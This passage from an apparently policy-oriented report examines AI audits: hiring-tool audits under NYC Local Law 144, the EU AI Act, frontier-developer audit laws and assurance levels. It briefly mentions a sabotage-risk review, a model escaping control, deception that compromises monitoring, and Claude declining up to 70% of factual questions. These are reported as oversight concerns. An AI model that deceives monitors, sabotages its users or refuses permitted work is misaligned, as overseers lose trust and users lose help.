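Another proposal is to repeat an audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint would each trigger a new audit. This is clearly better than a fixed date, but it can't catch changes that nobody announces, so deployers also need a small test that they run regularly. For the venture fund, 5,400 calls are enough to detect a change of about 0.10 in the *d* for elite education. Detecting a change half that size would take about four times as many calls, and detecting one twice that size would take about a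 quarter as many. In October, Claude completed 5,400 calls in a little over an hour, so the test takes little time where a program can count the results. But a regular test covers only the faults it was written for. It should at least include both the decision and the amount, or it would miss what happened with DeepSeek.

Lawmakers or customers could also require longer notice, which would help with retirements. But a strict rule against changing a model would delay repairs too. Voters presumably benefited when ChatGPT gained official election data in October, even though the product no longer matched an earlier audit. Requiring developers to announce and describe changes promptly would avoid most of this conflict.

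Deployers make their own changes, which a provider's records will not show. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that each organisation keep an audit trail, a record of what changed, when, and who approved it. The trail should be tamper-evident, meaning that altering an old entry leaves a detectable trace. A common method is to include in each entry a code calculated from the previous one, so that if someone later alters an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next.

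They illustrate the need with an invented bank. It fine-tunes a provider's model on old customer-service conversations, connects it to a list of current mortgage rates, and releases it to some customers. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was running when the assistant made the recommendation, which instructions and settings were active, whether anyone had made an emergency fix, and who had authorised it. In many companies, that information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails.

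Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations keep an audit trail that records approvals and exceptions alongside technical details, with shared identifiers to connect a provider's trail to a deployer's. They supply open-source software for this and describe the extra work as modest. The trail would make an investigation much easier, but it does not test anything, and securing the record does not correct false entries. If a provider keeps its trail private, the deployer can trace a problem no further back than the model's name.

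Verifiable fine-tuning would replace some of that trust with cryptographic proof. Whoever fine-tunes a model would publish codes that commit them to the starting weights and the training data, along with a proof that the stated training procedure produced the final weights from them. In principle, the proof need not reveal the data. An employer could then confirm that its CV screener came from the model an auditor had examined, and that the vendor had added no undeclared training examples. Proofs for large models take a great deal of computation. The employer would also need evidence that the vendor was running those final weights, and it would still have to test the screener for bias, because the proof would cover only the training procedure.

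## What audit laws and working auditors have shown

Few deployers will collect this kind of evidence unless a law or a customer requires it. New York City has required audits of hiring tools under Local Law 144 since July 2023, long enough for researchers to see how employers respond. Much of what went wrong could happen under any audit law, even one that covered only software like the retailer's. General-purpose models add another problem, because a recruiter can turn a chatbot into a hiring tool by typing a sentence.

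### How many employers published an audit

Counts of the audits published under the law range from 13 to 116, mostly because researchers counted different things.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found 19 reports within a month of the law taking effect. Employers had posted 14, and software vendors, which the law does not cover, had posted the other five. The figure of 19 that Gaebler and colleagues and others repeat probably comes from this count.

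That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and for the notices that tell applicants about a tool, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit and 13 with a notice. Some employers had posted the same audit report, so there were only 13 different reports. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

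The true rate among New York employers may well be lower than 5%, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had published audits. The rest of the list was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made the most complete count of published audits in *Auditing the Audits*. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them vendors, so at most 31 employers were known to have published an audit in the law's first 16 months. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had done so, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants.

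### Why a missing audit proves little

Local Law 144 applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test.

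An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit that it keeps private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that counting audits would not reveal.

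Employers also have a reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. Publishing an impact ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more, and no federal rule protects employers who publish. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

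The law was supposed to work partly through the threat of a federal investigation, which would push employers towards fairer tools. That threat also makes it safer for them to publish nothing. As federal support for disparate-impact rules weakens, publishing a bad result may become less risky, but employers will also be under less pressure to act on it.

Applicants were also supposed to put pressure on employers by avoiding those with unfair tools. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the reports they found had enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who objects to the tool can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer usually does not have to provide one.

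### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios (2.3%) in the reports they collected were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The figures differ partly because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, and a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random and every audit had 20 of them, about 38% of audits would have at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also covered a longer period and more reports. All the low ratios they found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

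Missing information makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* further applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

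s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The retailer's software selected 66 of 300 women and 30% of the men. If another 100 applicants had not stated their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 16.5%, if all 100 were women who were rejected, to 41.5%, if all 100 were women who were selected. The women's impact ratio would then be between 0.55 and 1.38.

On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have true values below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. An auditor with the original records could narrow the range by checking how many of the unknown applicants the software selected.

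About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real hiring data. In at least one, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit would find approximate equality whatever the tool did. In another, every group had the same selection rate.

Real data can be hard to interpret as well. The city lets auditors pool records from several employers, and reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably contained the same results for HireVue's tools. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, and in 62% of audits they could not tell which jobs were covered. Yet a tool's effects can vary between jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

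Gerchick and colleagues also could not always compare one year with the next. They found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one. Without a version number, it was hard to tell whether a ratio had changed because of different applicants or different software. This is a bigger problem with a model that the provider can change without renaming it than with ordinary hiring software.

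### Two years of weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that state auditors made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

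DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These were not proven violations, but the gap suggests that the city's review was superficial. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Even a careful review of published audits would have missed employers that published nothing.

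It is less clear how much of this the law made unavoidable. Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. But after the Comptroller's report, the department agreed to interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate, so it apparently could have done more.

There are signs of change in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a DCWP with more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm's advice to companies includes listing their automated hiring tools. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in predicting a crackdown. The department's early priorities also included pricing and subscriptions, which will take some of its attention away from hiring.

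More staff and better complaint handling would help enforce any audit law, but inspectors would still need guidance on how to treat a tool whose function depends on what a recruiter types into it.

### What auditors report

Auditors know about work that never becomes public. In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten of its leaders for *Who Audits the Auditors?* They recommended mandatory independent audits and the publication of key findings. New York put roughly these requirements into effect the following year. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and reviewed about 400 auditing tools. Many of the tools helped auditors evaluate a system, but few helped them hold anyone accountable for what they found.

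In interviews about Local Law 144 that Wright and colleagues summarise, people in the auditing industry said that many, and perhaps most, hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditing companies had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

If those accounts are true, some audits have not been published, but the interviews cannot show how many. Auditors know only their own clients, who may have asked for an audit because they were already worried, and auditors benefit commercially if people believe that bias is common.

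Nine of the 386 ratios are low, which seems hard to reconcile with the claim that most tools violate the rule. Just over half of published audits contain at least one low ratio, which fits the claim better. The high ratios in the published reports are therefore weaker evidence that employers hide bad results than Wright and colleagues suggest. The auditors' statements about particular clients are better evidence.

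Lam and colleagues, most of whom work for the auditing company BABL AI, distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the client tests it and the auditor checks the evidence. They designed their criteria for Local Law 144 around verification, partly because it is more efficient for a client with its own testing team and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves judge their own work. They accept that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

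Verification has a further drawback with a general-purpose model, because the client chooses the prompts and the auditor may never query the model. Cen and Alur regard querying the model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Readers of a report may not know which approach the auditor took. When Lam and colleagues wrote in 2024, the industry had no agreed procedures or official certification.

In a 2025 account, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that organisations seeking audits are strongly committed to compliance. That may be true of their clients, but it isn't evidence about employers who never ask for an audit. The pair's company sells a cheaper, automated version of its audits that covers only what the city requires, and a law that defines audits narrowly will tend to create demand for audits like these.

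None of these accounts comes from a representative survey of people who audit general-purpose models. They are most reliable on practical matters, such as what data clients supply and what happens to a report, and least reliable on how common bias is.

### Is a CV summary a "simplified output"?

New York City's audit law may not cover a recruiter who pastes CVs into a public chatbot and asks for a summary of each. A chatbot is a computational process derived from machine learning, as the law requires, but the process must also issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", which the employer uses to substantially assist or replace its own judgement.

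A neutral summary of a CV probably falls outside the law, because each of the law's examples sorts or judges applicants and a neutral summary does not. The wording leaves room for doubt, since a summary is simpler than a CV and the word "including" suggests that the list of examples is incomplete. A summary that ends with "a strong candidate for interview" contains a recommendation, even if the recruiter didn't ask for one.

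How the recruiter uses the answer matters as well:

| What the recruiter asks for | What the recruiter does with it | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of each CV | Reads it before reading the CV | Probably not |
| A summary of each CV | Reads it instead of the CV | Unclear: the recruiter relies on it alone, but it may not be a "simplified output" |
| A summary and a score from 1 to 5 | Interviews everyone who scores 4 or 5 | Almost certainly |
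| A summary and a score from 1 to 5 | Gives the score less weight than experience | Probably not |
| The five best applicants | Interviews those five | Almost certainly |

The same model can produce all of these answers. In their experiment, Gaebler and colleagues used a single prompt to request a prose summary and several ratings, including an overall recommendation from 1 to 5. They asked for the summary partly because writing it first tends to improve the ratings. An employer that gave recruiters only the summary might not be subject to the law, even though the model had done much the same work.

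Seshadri and colleagues' findings on tone and readability suggest that summaries may be harmful. If the law covered them, the obvious substitute for a selection rate would be to compare which applicants the recruiter invited after reading the summaries, but that would test the recruiter and the chatbot together.

Even when the law clearly applies, an audit may be difficult to carry out. The employer must get one before anyone uses the tool, but may not know that a recruiter is using a chatbot. DCWP advises employers to keep records of all the electronic tools they use in hiring and how they use them, but those records would probably not include a conversation in the recruiter's personal account.

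The auditor would also have to decide what counts as the tool, because recruiters may prompt the same chatbot differently. One asks for "the best five", another pastes in the job advertisement, and a third adds a description of the company. Karvonen and Marks found that adding such a description can bring out racial bias. Records from other employers using the same chatbot would help little if their prompts were different. The law also puts no duty on the chatbot's provider.

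An employer can solve much of this by approving one model and one prompt, requiring recruiters to use them through a company account, and keeping the answers with the hiring decisions. The chatbot then works much like single-purpose software, and an auditor can calculate impact ratios in the usual way, at least until the provider changes the model. But the employer has to do this before the audit, and an employer that believes its recruiters only ask for summaries has little legal reason to do so.

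Other states define the covered uses of AI differently. Colorado's proposed rules would exclude tools that employers use only to summarise, organise or present information for a person to review, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. A plain summary would therefore be exempt. The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the state's attorney general was still asking for views on when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Illinois's proposed rules are broader, but they would require employers to give notice, which is much easier than auditing a chatbot. According to Paul Hastings' *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*, the requirement would apply whenever an employer uses AI "to influence or facilitate" a covered decision, which would seem to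 include a summary that helps a recruiter choose.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of duties for AI systems with high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models.

The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as those on data, transparency and human oversight. Cen and Alur note that the provider must monitor the system afterwards and repeat the assessment if someone substantially modifies it.

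For hiring software, the provider can carry out this assessment itself, so it is not an audit in the sense of an independent examination. Lam and colleagues, however, cite an argument that conformity assessments should count as audits anyway. The EU's Digital Services Act does require very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year.

A rule based on intended purpose works for the retailer's software because its vendor sells it for hiring. But the provider of a general-purpose chatbot may not mention hiring at all. Article 25 of the Act deals with this by transferring the provider's duties to whoever gives the system a high-risk purpose.

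| What happens | Who has the provider's duties for the hiring system | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| An employer buys CV software and follows the instructions | The vendor | Have competent people oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs and inform applicants |
| An employer substantially modifies that software | The employer | Complete a new conformity assessment |
| An employer turns a general-purpose system into a CV screener | The employer | Complete a conformity assessment, with the documentation and risk management it requires |

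The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can therefore limit its obligations with a sentence in its terms of use, and an employer that ignores that restriction takes on duties it may be unable to fulfil.

The recruiter with the public chatbot is a harder case here too, because it is debatable whether typing a prompt changes a system's intended purpose. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work. A system that only lists an applicant's previous jobs might therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that writes a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses probably would not.

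The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training content, have a policy on copyright, and tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. None of these duties requires the provider to test whether a particular employer's screener treats men and women alike.

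Fine-tuning rarely makes a deployer responsible for the model itself. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. K2-Horizon, the Abu Dhabi model described earlier, was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, so a third would be more than 5 trillion. An employer that fine-tuned it on 10,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens. It would be the provider of a high-risk hiring system but not of the model inside it.

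This arrangement handles adaptable models better than Local Law 144 because the duties depend on how a model is used, even if its original provider never intended that use. But it relies on companies to recognise when they have become providers, much as New York relies on employers to decide whether they are covered. It also makes the employer vouch for a system whose training data the employer cannot inspect, so its assessment is limited by the information the model's provider passes on.

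There is little enforcement to learn from yet. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the high-risk duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so employers need to use the date in the amended text.

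## Audits of the companies that develop the models

An employer that turns a chatbot into a CV screener must rely on what the provider tells it about the model. Auditing the provider would make that information easier to trust, and such audits have become the main response to the failure of product-style audits. Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan for them in January 2026. Since then, Illinois has made them compulsory from 2028, and six large companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

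These efforts concern "frontier" developers, the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best available. Legislators generally define the term by computing power, revenue or spending.

### Outside assessment at the end of 2025

By December 2025, outsiders tested leading models fairly often, but their tests seldom resembled financial audits. Most testers had the same black-box access as any customer. A few got access before a model's release, though rarely more than a few weeks before, and they sometimes had only days to test it. Companies and evaluators negotiated each contract separately and kept it confidential, so readers usually could not tell who had set the scope of a test or who could block publication of the results. Some companies mentioned outside evaluators in their reports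 without naming them.

Brundage and colleagues also describe practical problems, including software faults that appeared only after hours of testing and providers that switched to weaker versions of a model when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, and such training could spoil any later test.

Evaluators mostly studied what a model could do, such as help with a cyberattack, and increasingly whether it tended to deceive people. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release. Mökander and colleagues thought in 2023 that governance audits of such companies could be done with existing methods, but hardly anyone was doing them.

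### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
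| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; training and test logs; staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules, in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
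| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | There was no major undisclosed training run, and earlier findings still hold | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; usually several independent teams; unannounced inspections; checks on the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

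At AAL-1, the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to confirm that customers get the model the auditor examined. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

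When Brundage and colleagues estimated dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, they assumed that large investments would begin soon. AAL-3 depends on reliable records of how a company uses its computing hardware, and AAL-4 on ways to prove that nobody has tampered with that hardware. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the two highest levels. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois law's $500 million threshold, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

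The levels measure how sure the auditor is and do not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Cases so far

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might work against the people or organisation using it. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the company's reasoning, test results, and descriptions of how it deployed and safeguarded the models. METR agreed overall with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not zero, but disputed parts of the argument. It also saw an unredacted version of the report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

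Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the co-authors work at METR, so their view is not fully independent, but the description seems fair because METR examined a company's argument about one kind of risk and relied largely on the company's evidence.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. In tests of factual accuracy without web search, OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 generally behaved at least as well as Claude.

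The result on factual accuracy is more useful to a clinic than anything in the sabotage review, because an assistant that guesses needs different safeguards from one that declines to answer. But the clinic's assistant searches a set of leaflets before it answers, and the test had no search, so the rates would not apply to it. The two companies also compete, so each had a commercial reason to find fault with the other, and perhaps a reason to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. Neither company examined how the other makes decisions.

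OpenAI has also let outsiders comment on its risk assessment before it was final. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, reviewers read drafts that focused on whether further training could give the model dangerous abilities, and sent back criticisms and recommendations. METR projected the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max forward using private statements from OpenAI about the progress the company expected. This is a sensible way to keep an assessment useful for longer, provided that OpenAI reports its expectations honestly and they are roughly right.

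METR's October 2026 study at Anthropic, for which its team had access close to an employee's, went much deeper than any of these. But it examined only how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. That matters a great deal for public safety but has little bearing on whether a hospital can trust Claude with a question about a drug.

### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on their models and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies power to check their claims. Neither law requires an independent audit. Advocates pushed for that requirement in both states, but it was dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois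 Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds an audit requirement. The text the Illinois General Assembly passed covers frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework and hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

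Compliance is a limited test of safety because the company writes the framework. The law specifies the subjects the framework must cover, but an auditor who confirms that a company followed an undemanding framework has not established that its models are safe. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Frontier AI auditors do not yet have such standards, as accountants do, but they have until 2028 to develop some.

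California and Virginia have started work on rules for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California measures, one to convene working groups on standards for auditors and the other to create a state register and bar anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors.

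The Illinois law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. But a hospital would not see the full results, because the developer is only required to publish a "high-level summary".

### Proposals in Congress

A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, included a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The more developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

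| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish a risk framework and have an annual independent compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | Over 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time |

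Besides checking compliance, the licensed organisation would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, so a company could not pass merely by following a weak framework. But weighing the benefits of a general-purpose model requires estimating what people will do with it, and nobody has a complete list of its uses. Company audits therefore face the same problem that Mökander and colleagues identified in product audits.

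The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors an unusual incentive to be strict, even with companies that pay them. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

The Act would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, including audits. Illinois's law is one of its targets. The Act would leave in place state rules on how deployers and users apply AI. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

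### The companies' pledge

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

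In December the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports that each company "will aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by 31 January. An auditor may therefore start work before a company has decided what its controls should achieve. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

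The pledge could still help, since it covers companies that have taken little part in outside assessment. But its controls deal mainly with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could fully comply with the pledge without anyone examining how its model treats job applicants.

### Auditors with a desk in the building

An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI and proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

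The main argument for on-site auditors is that they can learn what documents leave out. They can ask an engineer why a test was dropped, compare the written release procedure with what staff do under pressure, and find out about a changed filter before it reaches customers. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, but he calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive".

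His first worry is that auditors who have a badge and a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks will come to think of the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offers evidence from AI companies, where the practice is too new to have a record, but Brundage and colleagues cite warnings from other industries. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes came after regulators had deferred too much to the manufacturer, and the collapse of Enron showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients.

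To reduce the risk, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would also have to fund the audit. These measures address the influence of jobs and fees better than that of friendships between auditors and the developer's staff. Regularly replacing the on-site auditors would help with friendships, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

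Chiodo and Edwards also object to redaction. Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. METR's October study was something of a compromise. METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended on what Anthropic had removed, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

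The remaining objection is that few organisations could assemble a team with the necessary skills. Chiodo holds that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they do not understand. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted only a few government bodies and a small number of specialised private evaluators, many of which focused on particular risks. They suggest that a lead auditor hire subcontractors to cover subjects outside its expertise.

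An audit team that followed Chiodo's rule and exactly matched the provider's staff would have nobody to check the deployer's work. Part of building a hospital's assistant, for example, happens at the hospital, where someone writes the system prompt and chooses the leaflets.

### What a hospital or an employer would learn

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant like the clinic's and an employer runs its fine-tuned CV screener, both on models from a provider that has just passed an audit.

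| What the hospital or employer wants to know | Can an audit of the provider help? |
|---|---|
| Does the provider protect customers' data and the model's weights? | Yes, if the audit covers information security |
| Did the provider run the safety tests it describes and follow its own release rules? | Yes, from AAL-2, in the areas sampled |
| Is the model in service the one the auditor examined? | From AAL-2, for the versions examined |
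| Did someone plant a hidden trigger in the training data? | Possibly, if the auditor can inspect that data |
| Does the hospital's assistant give patients correct doses? | No |
| Does the employer's screener select men and women at similar rates? | No |

The first four answers are useful because neither the hospital nor the employer could easily get them alone. They are also cheap when shared. If 10,000 employers depended on one provider, a $1 million audit would cost the equivalent of $100 per employer. Brundage and colleagues also expect some insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

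The last two answers depend on the hospital's leaflets and filter and on the past applications that the employer used for fine-tuning. The provider's auditor sees none of these. More access to the provider would not change that, because even the provider's own staff do not know how often the hospital's filter lets a wrong dose through.

An audit limited to catastrophic risk would be even less informative. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover the harm if the hospital's assistant injured 60 patients over a year by giving wrong doses in separate conversations, or if a screener wrongly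 rejected thousands of women. MultiState notes that the three state laws also concentrate on the most severe harms.

Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors look at behaviour that developers did not intend, if it could cause large-scale harm. They give false medical information as an example of a failure that developers need to prevent. An auditor following their plan might report that a model tends to produce false doses when its uncertainty is high, and the hospital would know to test for that. But the plan does not cover companies that only deploy models they did not develop.

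The plan is also written for models whose weights stay with the developer. According to the paper, only part of it applies to models whose weights are released. If an employer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, there may be no audited company responsible for that model.

How much of an audit a deployer can use also depends on what the developer publishes. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Suppose an auditor found that a model rarely invents doses with web search on and the developer's standard filter in place. If the published report includes those conditions, a hospital whose assistant has no web search and a different filter can see that it needs to run the test again. If the developer publishes only a high-level summary stating that it passed, the hospital can't tell whether the finding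 applies to its assistant.
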